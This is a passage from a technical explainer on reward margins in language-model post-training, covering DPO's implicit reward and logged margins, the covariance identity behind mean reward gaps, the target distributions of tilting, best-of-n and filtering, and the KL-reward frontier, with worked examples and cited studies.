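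Evaluators can also use the sigmoid without training on it, by computing the implied win rate from the same scores as the margin. Reporting both would show when a margin rests on a few extreme prompts. The implied win rate's accuracy depends on the reward model's calibration. Fu and colleagues found that it tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8, which for a single pair is a reward difference of 1.4, but tracked them poorly above that.

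## Is the margin reported in direct preference training the same thing?

No, programs for direct preference optimization (DPO) log a pair margin, which they call a reward margin. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, an open-source program, defines its "rewards/margins" metric as the average difference in reward between the chosen and rejected responses in a preference dataset. Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* describes a similar metric. The rewards are DPO's implicit rewards, which compare the trained model with a reference model. In Hugging Face's program, the reference is by default the model before DPO, usually an instruction-tuned checkpoint.

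### Where the implicit reward comes from

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\beta$ sets the cost of moving away from it. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns this into

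$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, gives a distribution $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore

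$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

an exponential tilt of the base model. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly, because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of the rejected response $y_r$ from that of the chosen response $y_c$. DPO puts the model in training, $\pi$, in the place of $\pi^*$. The implicit reward is then $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$, and the implicit margin is

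$$\hat m=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}.$$

The DPO loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(\hat m)$, the Bradley–Terry loss with implicit rewards.

The implicit margin equals the difference in the true reward only if training reaches the optimum. Before that, the two can differ widely. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, describe a pair for which a language model's implicit reward was 5.5 higher for the correct answer, while a reward model scored the other answer 6.2 higher.

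### How it differs from the reward margin

A reward margin compares the trained model's responses with the base model's, while an implicit margin compares two responses from a fixed dataset, and the trained model may be very unlikely to write either of them.

The reward margin also relies on a separate reward model, whereas DPO uses the trained model to score itself. Suppose an evaluator used the implicit reward to compute an ordinary reward margin, with fresh samples from both models. From the definitions, the result would be

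$$\beta\,\big[\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big],$$

which is positive whenever the two models differ. A model that had learned to write gibberish would get a large positive margin over its base model. The implicit reward can't show whether a change was an improvement unless there are outside labels, and in DPO those labels exist only for the responses in the dataset.

The scale of the implicit margin depends on $\beta$. For the same two models and the same pairs, the margin at $\beta=0.5$ is five times the margin at $\beta=0.1$. A logged margin can also disagree with the logged rewards. A sample log in the guide from Thinking Machines lists an average chosen reward of 0.0536, an average rejected reward of 0.0322 and a margin of 0.0021. The two rewards differ by about 0.021, about ten times the listed margin, and only the larger figure is compatible with the loss in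 the same log. The program probably multiplied by a $\beta$ of 0.1 twice. Subtracting the two rewards oneself is safer than relying on the logged margin.

### Why the margin can rise while the preferred answer becomes less likely

Take $\beta=0.1$ and a pair of responses that both have a log-probability of −10 under the base model. Training could change them in any of these ways:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Implicit margin |
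|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to −12 | −10 to −20 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| −10 to −2 | stays at −10 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| −10 to −1 | −10 to −9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In all three cases the margin rises from 0 to 0.8 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37. But in the first row the preferred answer becomes about seven times less likely. In the last row the rejected answer becomes almost three times more likely, which would be a serious failure if people had rejected it for being dangerous.

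The loss allows all three outcomes because it depends only on the difference. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain how training arrives at the unwanted ones. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which to change the model's weights to raise each one fastest. A small DPO step moves the weights along $g_c-g_r$, so the log-probabilities change by approximately

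$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)\approx C\big(\|g_c\|^2-\langle g_c,g_r\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g_c,g_r\rangle-\|g_r\|^2\big),$$

where $C$ is positive. Subtracting the second from the first gives $C\|g_c-g_r\|^2$, so to this approximation the margin never falls. The separate changes depend on the inner product $\langle g_c,g_r\rangle$, which is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. If $\|g_c\|^2=4$, $\|g_r\|^2=9$ and the inner product is 5, the chosen log-probability changes by $-C$ and the rejected one by $-4C$. Both fall, and the margin grows by $3C$. If the chosen response has the larger gradient instead, both can rise.

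Both patterns occurred when Yuan and colleagues trained models on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. By the end of training, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities had both risen for Mistral 7B and both fallen for Llama-3 8B, while the margin grew for each model. Words that the two responses share make their gradients similar. Yuan and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small on responses that named the sentiment of a tweet. The chosen response became more likely when the responses were just "Positive." and "Negative.", but less likely when both continued with the same words, and a longer shared ending made the drop larger. The formulas don't fully explain this result, because the measured gradients did not meet the formulas' condition for the chosen response to become less likely. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the small-step approximation was too loose.

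Several variants of DPO add a term that rewards a high probability for the chosen response, and in the Mistral 7B runs those variants raised that probability. Whether that matters depends on where the responses came from. If a person or a much stronger model wrote the chosen response, developers would normally want it to become more likely. If both responses were sampled from the model itself, the chosen one may only be the less bad of the two, and its probability can fall because better answers have become more likely.

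### Whether it predicts the quality of generated text

DPO programs also report an accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive implicit margin. A pair can count as correct even when the trained model still gives the rejected response a higher probability, because the margin measures change from the base model. If the base model gives the rejected response a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen one's, then at $\beta=0.1$ the implicit margin has to exceed 2 before the trained model gives the chosen response the higher probability.

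Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that such reversals are rare in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The margin rose steadily for most pairs, but at the lowest held-out loss, training had reversed the order of fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly.

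Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the model's generated text, since ranking the dataset correctly is not the goal. Early in training, the win rate and the share of correctly ranked pairs rose together. Later the win rate fell while the ranking kept improving. The loss on held-out pairs was still declining at that point, so a held-out margin probably would not have revealed the drop either. Zhang and Ranganath show in theory that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate, and recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate.

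Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested how well the implicit reward works as a judge. They started from six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained two reward models from each, using the same data and the same loss. One was an ordinary reward model, and the other used the implicit reward. Trained on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, they picked the preferred response in the following shares of test pairs, averaged over the six models and three training runs of each:

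| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward was worse on familiar material but better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness on familiar material to a reliance on particular words. An ordinary reward model scores an internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. An update to the implicit reward raises the probability of specific tokens, which can lower the reward of a response that makes the same point in different words.

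The effect was most extreme in a smaller experiment, where Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Ordinary and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. This is a problem for the logged margin because a model's own answers are rarely worded like the ones in the dataset.

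A model can have nearly perfect implicit accuracy and still produce useless output. In another test, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes through a graph, where the chosen route visited every point once and returned to its start. On new graphs, the implicit reward identified the valid route 99.3% of the time, but the model could not generate a single valid route. The implicit reward is higher for a valid route whenever that route has gained probability relative to the invalid one during training. If training makes a correct answer a thousand times more likely, its implicit reward at $\beta=0.1$ rises by 0.69, but an answer that started with a probability of one in a trillion still has a probability of only one in a billion.

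The graph task is artificial, and a model whose implicit reward ranks responses poorly can still generate good ones. These studies suggest that the implicit margin is weak evidence about the quality of generated text, especially once training has moved the model far from its starting point.

### Margins from likelihood alone

One can also compute a model's pair margin without a reference model. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, Li (2026) scores each response by its average log-probability per token and subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred one's. Li applied this to pretrained and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. "Agreement" in the table is the share of pairs with a positive margin.

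| Model size | Agreement, pretrained | Agreement, instruction-tuned | Mean margin, pretrained | Mean margin, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 61.5% | 62.5% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 67.2% | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 3B | 69.3% | 72.3% | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 7B | 72.6% | 77.1% | 0.20 | 0.35 |

For the 7B models, the 95% intervals for the mean margin are 0.18 to 0.22 and 0.32 to 0.38, so the increase is well outside sampling error. For the two smallest sizes, the intervals overlap.

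Subtracting the pretrained model's mean margin from the instruction-tuned model's gives an implicit margin over the pretrained model, averaged per token and with $\beta=1$. For the 7B pair, it is 0.15. This is about as close as a likelihood statistic comes to a margin over a base model, but it is computed on benchmark responses rather than the models' own.

Li warns that likelihood is not preference. A response can be likely because its style, format or vocabulary is common. A few very improbable sequences can also dominate the mean. Agreement tended to be high on code and lower on refusals and other safety-related pairs, so the overall average depends on the benchmark's mix of pairs.

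### What the logged margin is good for

The implicit margin is useful for monitoring a training run. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that it should start at zero for every pair, however different the two responses are in quality, because the trained model and the reference are identical at the start. A nonzero value at the first step suggests that the program loaded the wrong reference model.

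If the margin then stays near zero, the model is learning little from the labels. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide, attributes an early plateau to a learning rate that is too low or a dataset with no more signal. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) gives an example of uninformative labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the margin grew when a 30-billion-parameter model judged which answers were better, but stayed near zero when a 1.7-billion-parameter pretrained model did. The small model's rankings correlated slightly negatively with the large model's (−0.20 on average). A plateau at a high margin is less worrying. The weight of a pair in the DPO update is $\sigma(-\hat m)$, which falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.007 at a margin of 5, so pairs the model has already learned barely affect it.

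Comparing the margin on training pairs with the margin on held-out pairs helps detect overfitting. If only the training margin keeps growing, the model is probably memorizing individual labels, including the mistaken ones. Plotting the chosen and rejected rewards separately is also useful. In the first row of the invented example, the chosen reward of −0.2 means that the chosen response became less probable, which the margin of 0.8 doesn't show.

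Developers can also use the implicit margin to choose training data. Huang and colleagues subtract the size of the implicit margin from the size of the reward model's margin to find pairs that the reward model separates clearly but the language model does not yet. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it both did better when trained on the top 40% of pairs by this measure than when trained on pairs selected by either margin alone.

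## Why can different fine-tuning methods produce the same mean reward gap?

The mean reward gap equals the covariance, under the base model, between a response's reward and the factor by which fine-tuning multiplied its probability. Very different sets of factors can have the same covariance with reward, so we can't tell from the gap alone which set a training method produced.

### The gap as a covariance

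For a single prompt $x$, let $w(y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability ratio of response $y$. A ratio of 2 means that training made the response twice as likely. If the base model gives some probability to everything the policy can produce, an average over the policy's responses is a weighted average over the base model's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,w(y)\,r(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,r].$$

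Replacing $r$ by the constant 1 gives $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]=1$, because the policy's probabilities sum to 1. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]=\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}(w,r).$$

The reward margin is the average of this covariance over prompts.

In an invented example, a prompt has four possible responses, each with a probability of 25% under the base model. The base model's mean reward is 1, and the three policies each have a mean reward of 1.5.

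| Response | Reward | Ratio, policy A | Ratio, policy B | Ratio, policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adequate answer, as a list | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Adequate answer, in prose | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Excellent answer | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Policy A never gives the wrong answer, while policy B gives it as often as the base model did but compensates by giving excellent answers more often. Policies A and C differ only in how they treat two responses with the same reward, so they can't be distinguished by any statistic computed from rewards alone. In general, a prompt with $K$ possible responses has $K$ ratios, and the gap and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 fix only two combinations of them, even though $K$ is extremely large for a language model.

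The identity holds for any measurable property of a response, such as its length. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive it for a single training step and identify it as a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average trait in a population. They tested it by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from the user, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The covariances between consecutive checkpoints, summed over training, closely matched the measured change in how often a wrong hint swayed the model. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test.

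Soubki and colleagues compared consecutive checkpoints, where the ratios stay close to 1. When a heavily trained policy is compared with its base model, a few rare responses can have very large ratios and dominate the estimate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used the identity to predict, from base-model samples alone, the gap that ideal KL-regularized training would reach. They typically needed fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, but more when the KL penalty was weak.

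The condition that the base model can produce the policy's responses matters most for training on text from elsewhere. If a share $m$ of the policy's responses are ones the base model never gives, the gap becomes

$$\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}(w,r)+m\,\big(\bar r_{\text{new}}-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]\big),$$

where $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ is the average reward of the new responses. If 20% of responses are new and score 5 above the base model's mean, they add 1 to the gap, even if the covariance is zero. Strictly speaking, a language model gives every text some probability unless its sampling settings rule out unlikely tokens. But a response with a base probability of one in a trillion will never turn up in anyone's sample, so in practice it counts as new.

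### The ratio each method aims at

KL-regularized reinforcement learning aims at the exponential tilt from the derivation of DPO, which has the ratio

$$w(y)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the KL penalty, written $\beta$ in that derivation. Each extra unit of reward multiplies a response's probability, relative to the others, by $e^{1/\lambda}$. DPO has the same target in theory, with the reward implied by its preference labels. If the labels come from a different source than the evaluator's reward model, DPO is tilting toward a different reward.

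Real RL runs may stop well short of the tilt. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched policies to edited reward models partway through RL and measured how features such as headers, lists and length changed. The early response didn't depend on the KL penalty, and the eventual response leveled off at about half of what the tilt predicts. After one kind of edit, the policy behaved as if the penalty were 0.003 to 0.007 larger than the one they had set, a discrepancy about as large as their standard penalty of 0.005. Two runs with the same nominal $\lambda$ could therefore have quite different ratios.

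To fine-tune on filtered samples, developers sample responses from the base model, keep those that score above a threshold and train on them with the ordinary next-token objective. If a share $q$ passes, the target distribution multiplies the base model's probability by $1/q$ for responses above the threshold and by 0 for those below it. The probability of a response that barely passes therefore rises by the same factor as that of the best one. Because this factor is the same for every response that passes, the target's KL divergence from the base model is $-\log q$. If developers use one threshold for all prompts, $q$ varies from prompt to prompt.

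Best-of-n depends only on how responses rank. Let $F$ be the probability that a fresh base response to the same prompt scores no higher than $y$. The winner of $n$ draws ranks at or below $y$ only if all $n$ draws do, which has probability $F^n$. When no single response is very likely, differentiating gives the ratio

$$w(y)\approx n\,F^{\,n-1}.$$

No response can become more than $n$ times as likely, however high its reward. (Fine-tuning on the best of every $n$ samples, instead of on all samples above a threshold, has this target too.) The KL divergence is the average of $\log n+(n-1)\log F$ over winning responses. A winner's rank $F$ has density $nF^{n-1}$ between 0 and 1, so $\log F$ averages $-1/n$, and

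$$\text{KL}\approx\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, because best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better output, but the formula gives 3.62 at $n=100$. The formula's error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely response. For $n=4$ and $\delta=0.001$ that is 0.024, so the formula is accurate for long, varied answers but unreliable for yes-or-no questions. Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n beats the base model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time.

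When a model is fine-tuned on demonstrations written by people or another model, the target is the distribution of the demonstrators' answers. The ratio is the demonstrators' probability of a response divided by the base model's, so it doesn't depend on the reward model. The mean reward gap is positive if the reward model scores the demonstrations higher on average than the base model's answers. It could be negative if the demonstrators are terse experts and the reward model favors long answers.

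Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, show that supervised fine-tuning, like DPO, can be described as learning an implicit reward. This is consistent with the point about demonstrations, because one can write any policy as the tilt of some reward by defining the reward as $\lambda\log w$. The implicit reward that supervised fine-tuning learns is high for whatever the demonstrators tended to write, and it need not resemble the reward model's score.

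### Four models with a gap of about 1

Suppose the base model's rewards on each prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Four idealized methods can each raise the mean by about 1. "Beats base" is the win rate against the base model, where the response with the higher reward wins.

| Method | Mean gap | KL (nats) | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | Beats base |
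|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt with $\lambda=1$ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.64 | 76% |
| Best-of-4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.07 | 80% |
| Keeping the top 38.1% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 81% |
| Tilt with $\lambda=\tfrac12$ on half the prompts, no change on the rest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | −1.28 | 71% |

Tilting the normal density by $e^{r}$ changes the exponent from $-r^2/2$ to $-r^2/2+r=-(r-1)^2/2+\tfrac12$. The new distribution is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the normalizing constant is $Z=e^{1/2}$. The log of the ratio of the new density to the base density is $r-\tfrac12$, which averages $\tfrac12$ under the new distribution, so the KL divergence is 0.50. The 5th percentile of the new distribution is $1-1.645=-0.64$. The difference between a new reward and an independent base reward has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so it is positive 76% of the time.

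**Best-of-4.** The largest of four standard normal draws averages 1.03. The KL formula gives $\log 4-\tfrac34=0.64$. The 5th percentile of reward is −0.07, where $F^4=0.05$ and so $F=0.473$. The best of four draws beats a fifth draw from the base model four times out of five, because each of the five is equally likely to be the highest.

If base rewards follow a standard normal distribution, keeping the top 38.1% of responses puts the cutoff at 0.303. The mean reward of the kept responses is the density at the cutoff divided by the share kept, or $0.381/0.381=1.00$. Their KL divergence from the base model is $-\log 0.381=0.96$. The 5th percentile of their rewards is 0.35, because $0.95\times0.381=36.2\%$ of base responses score above that value. Their ranks among base responses are spread evenly between 0.619 and 1, so they beat 81% of base responses on average.

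**The uneven tilt.** With $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the tilt raises the mean reward by 2 on the tilted prompts and gives a KL divergence of $2^2/2=2$ nats. Averaging with the unchanged prompts gives a reward gap of 1 and a KL divergence of 1.0 nats. The policy beats the base model 92% of the time on the tilted prompts and 50% on the others, or 71% overall. Across all prompts, the 5th percentile of reward is −1.28, and nearly all the responses below it come from the unchanged prompts.

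The ratios behind these figures have little in common:

| Base reward of the response | Tilt with $\lambda=1$ | Best-of-4 | Top 38.1% | Tilt with $\lambda=\tfrac12$, tilted prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 12 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 55 |

The tilt still produces many mediocre responses but offsets them with a long tail of excellent ones. The cutoff removes everything below the threshold but does little to favor the best responses. Reporting the KL divergence alongside the margin doesn't always distinguish such models either. The cutoff and the uneven tilt differ by at most 0.04 on both measures, even though the cutoff improved responses to every prompt and the uneven tilt left responses to half of them unchanged.

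A normal distribution is a simplification. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, found that base-model rewards on a prompt looked like a mixture of normal distributions. Under strong assumptions, they derive that best-of-$n$ approximates a tilt that gets stronger as $n$ grows. For normal rewards with standard deviation 1, their formula matches best-of-100 to a tilt with $\lambda=0.42$. This tilt has a gap of 2.37, while the true best-of-100 gap is 2.51. The approximation is much rougher for best-of-4, giving a gap of 0.81 when the true gap is 1.03. Even when the means agree, the spreads differ. Under this normal model, the tilted rewards keep a standard deviation of 1, while the best of 100 has one of about 0.43.

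### When equal means do pin down the model

There is an exception to all this. The tilt has the highest mean reward of any policy at its KL divergence, and Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that it is the only policy that does. They also show that a policy which nearly matches the tilt's reward, without exceeding its KL divergence, must be close to the tilt itself. The reasoning rests on an exact relation. For any policy $\pi$ and the tilt $\pi_\lambda$,

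$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)=\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\text{KL}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_0)-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r]}{\lambda}.$$

If the two mean rewards are equal, the last term vanishes, and the policy's distance from the tilt is the amount by which its KL divergence from the base model exceeds the tilt's. In the worked example, best-of-4 is 0.11 nats from the tilt with $\lambda=1$, the cutoff is 0.46 and the uneven tilt is 0.50, so only best-of-4 is similar to the tilt. To conclude this, a reader needs the KL divergence and the best reward available at that divergence, not only the margin.

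When rewards can only be 0 or 1, as when a program checks mathematics answers, there are fewer ways to produce the same mean reward gap. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and a trained model 60%. If training reweighted responses by reward alone, then every correct response became 3 times as likely and every wrong one half as likely. At the same accuracy, a tilt, a cutoff and best-of-n can then differ only in how they divide their gains among prompts.

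In practice, training can favor some correct responses over others. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) measures how concentrated a policy has become by its coverage cost, which is the ratio of the policy's probability to the base model's, averaged over the policy's own responses. Among policies that always earn the highest reward, the lowest possible coverage cost on a prompt is 1 divided by the base model's probability of a top-scoring response. If the base model is correct 20% of the time, a policy that keeps all the correct responses in their old proportions reaches this minimum, which is 5. A policy that always gives a single correct response with a base probability of 1% has the same margin but a coverage cost of 100.

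### Why real training runs end up with similar means

The identity shows that different models can have equal mean reward gaps, but it gives no reason to expect this, since two methods could just as well reach gaps of 0.3 and 2. In practice, separately developed methods often reach similar gaps, which needs a separate explanation based on how people train models. Most of the controlled comparisons support that explanation indirectly, because they report accuracy or win rates instead of a reward model's mean score.

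One cause is that the methods share their training signal. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with 20 variants of DPO, five runs each, using the same data and code. On GSM8K's school math problems, no variant was significantly better than plain DPO, which averaged 49.8%. But with so few runs and a strict threshold for 19 comparisons, the test could miss sizable differences. Li counts the best variant, ORPO, as tied with DPO even though it averaged 53.9%.

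Li's broader comparison is evidence against convergence. These are GSM8K accuracies before and after training:

| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO | SimPO | RL (a GRPO variant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% | 38.7% | 58.0% |
| 7B | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 85.8% | – |

The gains at 1.5B range from 7.5 to 26.8 points, and SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, ranks worst at that size and best at the larger one. Part of the spread comes from data, since SFT learned from reference solutions and the preference methods learned from pairs of the model's own answers. But on three general benchmarks outside mathematics, all the 1.5B models scored within 0.3 points of the untrained model's 59.3%. The methods produced nearly the same gap there because training on school mathematics barely changed performance.

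Tuning each method separately makes their results more similar. Li gave every method the same learning rate and, where it applied, the same $\beta$ of 0.1. SimPO divides log-probabilities by response length, so the same $\beta$ gives it a much weaker signal, which may partly explain its poor result at 1.5B. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, instead searched at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each of eight methods, and compared the best version of each. On summaries written by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and judged by GPT-4o, the eight methods won between 87.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, against 35.6% for the SFT model they started from. Adding and tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points, about eight times the remaining gap between the best and worst methods. When every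 team searches for its best checkpoint and reports that one, much of the difference between methods disappears from the published results.

The difference between methods doesn't disappear completely. With an 8-billion-parameter model and more varied prompts, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that methods that compare the chosen response with the rejected one scored 19.0% to 21.5% on the ArenaHard benchmark, while methods that raise or lower each response's probability separately scored 13.5% to 17.3%. On an easy task like short summaries, nearly every method has a win rate close to 100%, so we can't use the win rate to tell which is better.

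Saturated rewards have a similar effect during training. A small GRPO step multiplies a response's probability by about $1+\eta A$, where $\eta$ is a small step size and $A=(r-\bar r)/\sigma$ is the response's reward in standard deviations from its group's mean. By the covariance identity, the mean reward then rises by

$$\text{Cov}(1+\eta A,\,r)=\eta\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma}=\eta\,\sigma.$$

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this rule to forecast the reward gains of RL runs from the SFT checkpoint, with a learning constant fitted to a single run. Progress is proportional to the remaining spread of rewards, $\sigma$. For a 0-or-1 reward, $\sigma$ is 0.50 when the model is right half the time and 0.10 when it is right 99% of the time. A fast run therefore slows down as it approaches the maximum reward, and slower runs catch up with it. This also happens with a reward model's scores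 once all the responses to a prompt score about the same.

The spread of rewards also vanishes on prompts that the base model almost never answers correctly. If a correct answer has a probability of one in a thousand and RL samples eight responses per prompt, fewer than 1% of the groups contain one. In the other groups, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Any method that learns from the base model's own samples is limited by how often that model produces good responses, so methods with the same base model tend to stop improving at similar points.

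*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares six RL algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, on competition mathematics. Their final accuracies on new problems from the same collection differed by at most 1.3 points. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions to two sample problems, which is consistent with training mainly reweighting existing responses. Yet all six algorithms ended more than 40 points below the share of problems that the base model could solve at least once in 256 attempts. They probably reached similar accuracies because they all failed to make use of the base model's rare correct answers.

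*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) supports this on a larger set of models. It compares 20 released RL models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics problems. The RL models did better because they finished within the token limit more often and were right more reliably on problems that both they and their starting models could finish. They rarely solved a problem that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries.

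The limit isn't absolute, however. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model with RL to write formal specifications for programs. Given 256 attempts per problem, the RL model solved 96.3% and its SFT starting point 85.7%. The RL model solved 33 problems that the SFT model did not, and missed one that the SFT model solved. Fine-tuning on outside demonstrations can also help a model solve problems its base model can't. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, while the version trained with RL did not.

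## How much reward can a given amount of change buy?

A model's KL divergence from the base model limits its reward margin. If the base model's rewards on a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest possible margin is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$, so doubling this maximum requires four times the divergence.

Researchers report reward and KL divergence together because a model can gain the same reward by changing a little or a lot. Beirami and colleagues give the usual reasoning that a small divergence implies the trained model keeps most of the base model's capabilities. At very small divergences, this is close to a guarantee. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the probability of any kind of response, such as one with a factual error, to $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$. This limit is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats but 100 points at 2 nats, which rules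 out nothing. Many training runs go well past 2 nats, where the divergence is only a rough indicator of what the model has kept. The divergence also covers only the prompts on which it was measured.

### How to read the curve

The usual plot has KL divergence on the horizontal axis and reward margin on the vertical axis. The base model sits at the origin, and each checkpoint of a training run, or each value of $n$ for best-of-n, is one point. The frontier is the curve of the highest possible margin at each divergence. For a point below the frontier, the vertical distance to the curve is the additional reward possible at that divergence, and the horizontal distance is the divergence beyond what that margin requires.

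The slope of the frontier at any point is $\lambda$, the strength of the KL penalty whose optimum lies there. The tilt maximizes reward minus $\lambda$ times the divergence, so at the optimum a small further move along the frontier raises the reward and the penalty equally. Where $\lambda=0.5$, another 0.1 nats of divergence adds about 0.05 units of reward. The frontier is steep near the origin and flattens as the divergence grows.

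Comparing two methods by margin alone can therefore mislead. Suppose rewards are normal with $\sigma=1$. A method with a margin of 2.0 at 6 nats has reached 58% of the limit of 3.46, while a method with a margin of 1.3 at 1 nat has reached 92% of the limit of 1.41.

When the plot averages over prompts, the frontier uses the same $\lambda$ on all of them. If the slopes differed, moving some divergence from a prompt with a low slope to one with a high slope would raise the average reward without increasing the average divergence. This is why the uneven tilt in the previous section's example needed 1.0 nats for a margin of 1, while an even tilt needed 0.5 nats.

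### The square-root bound

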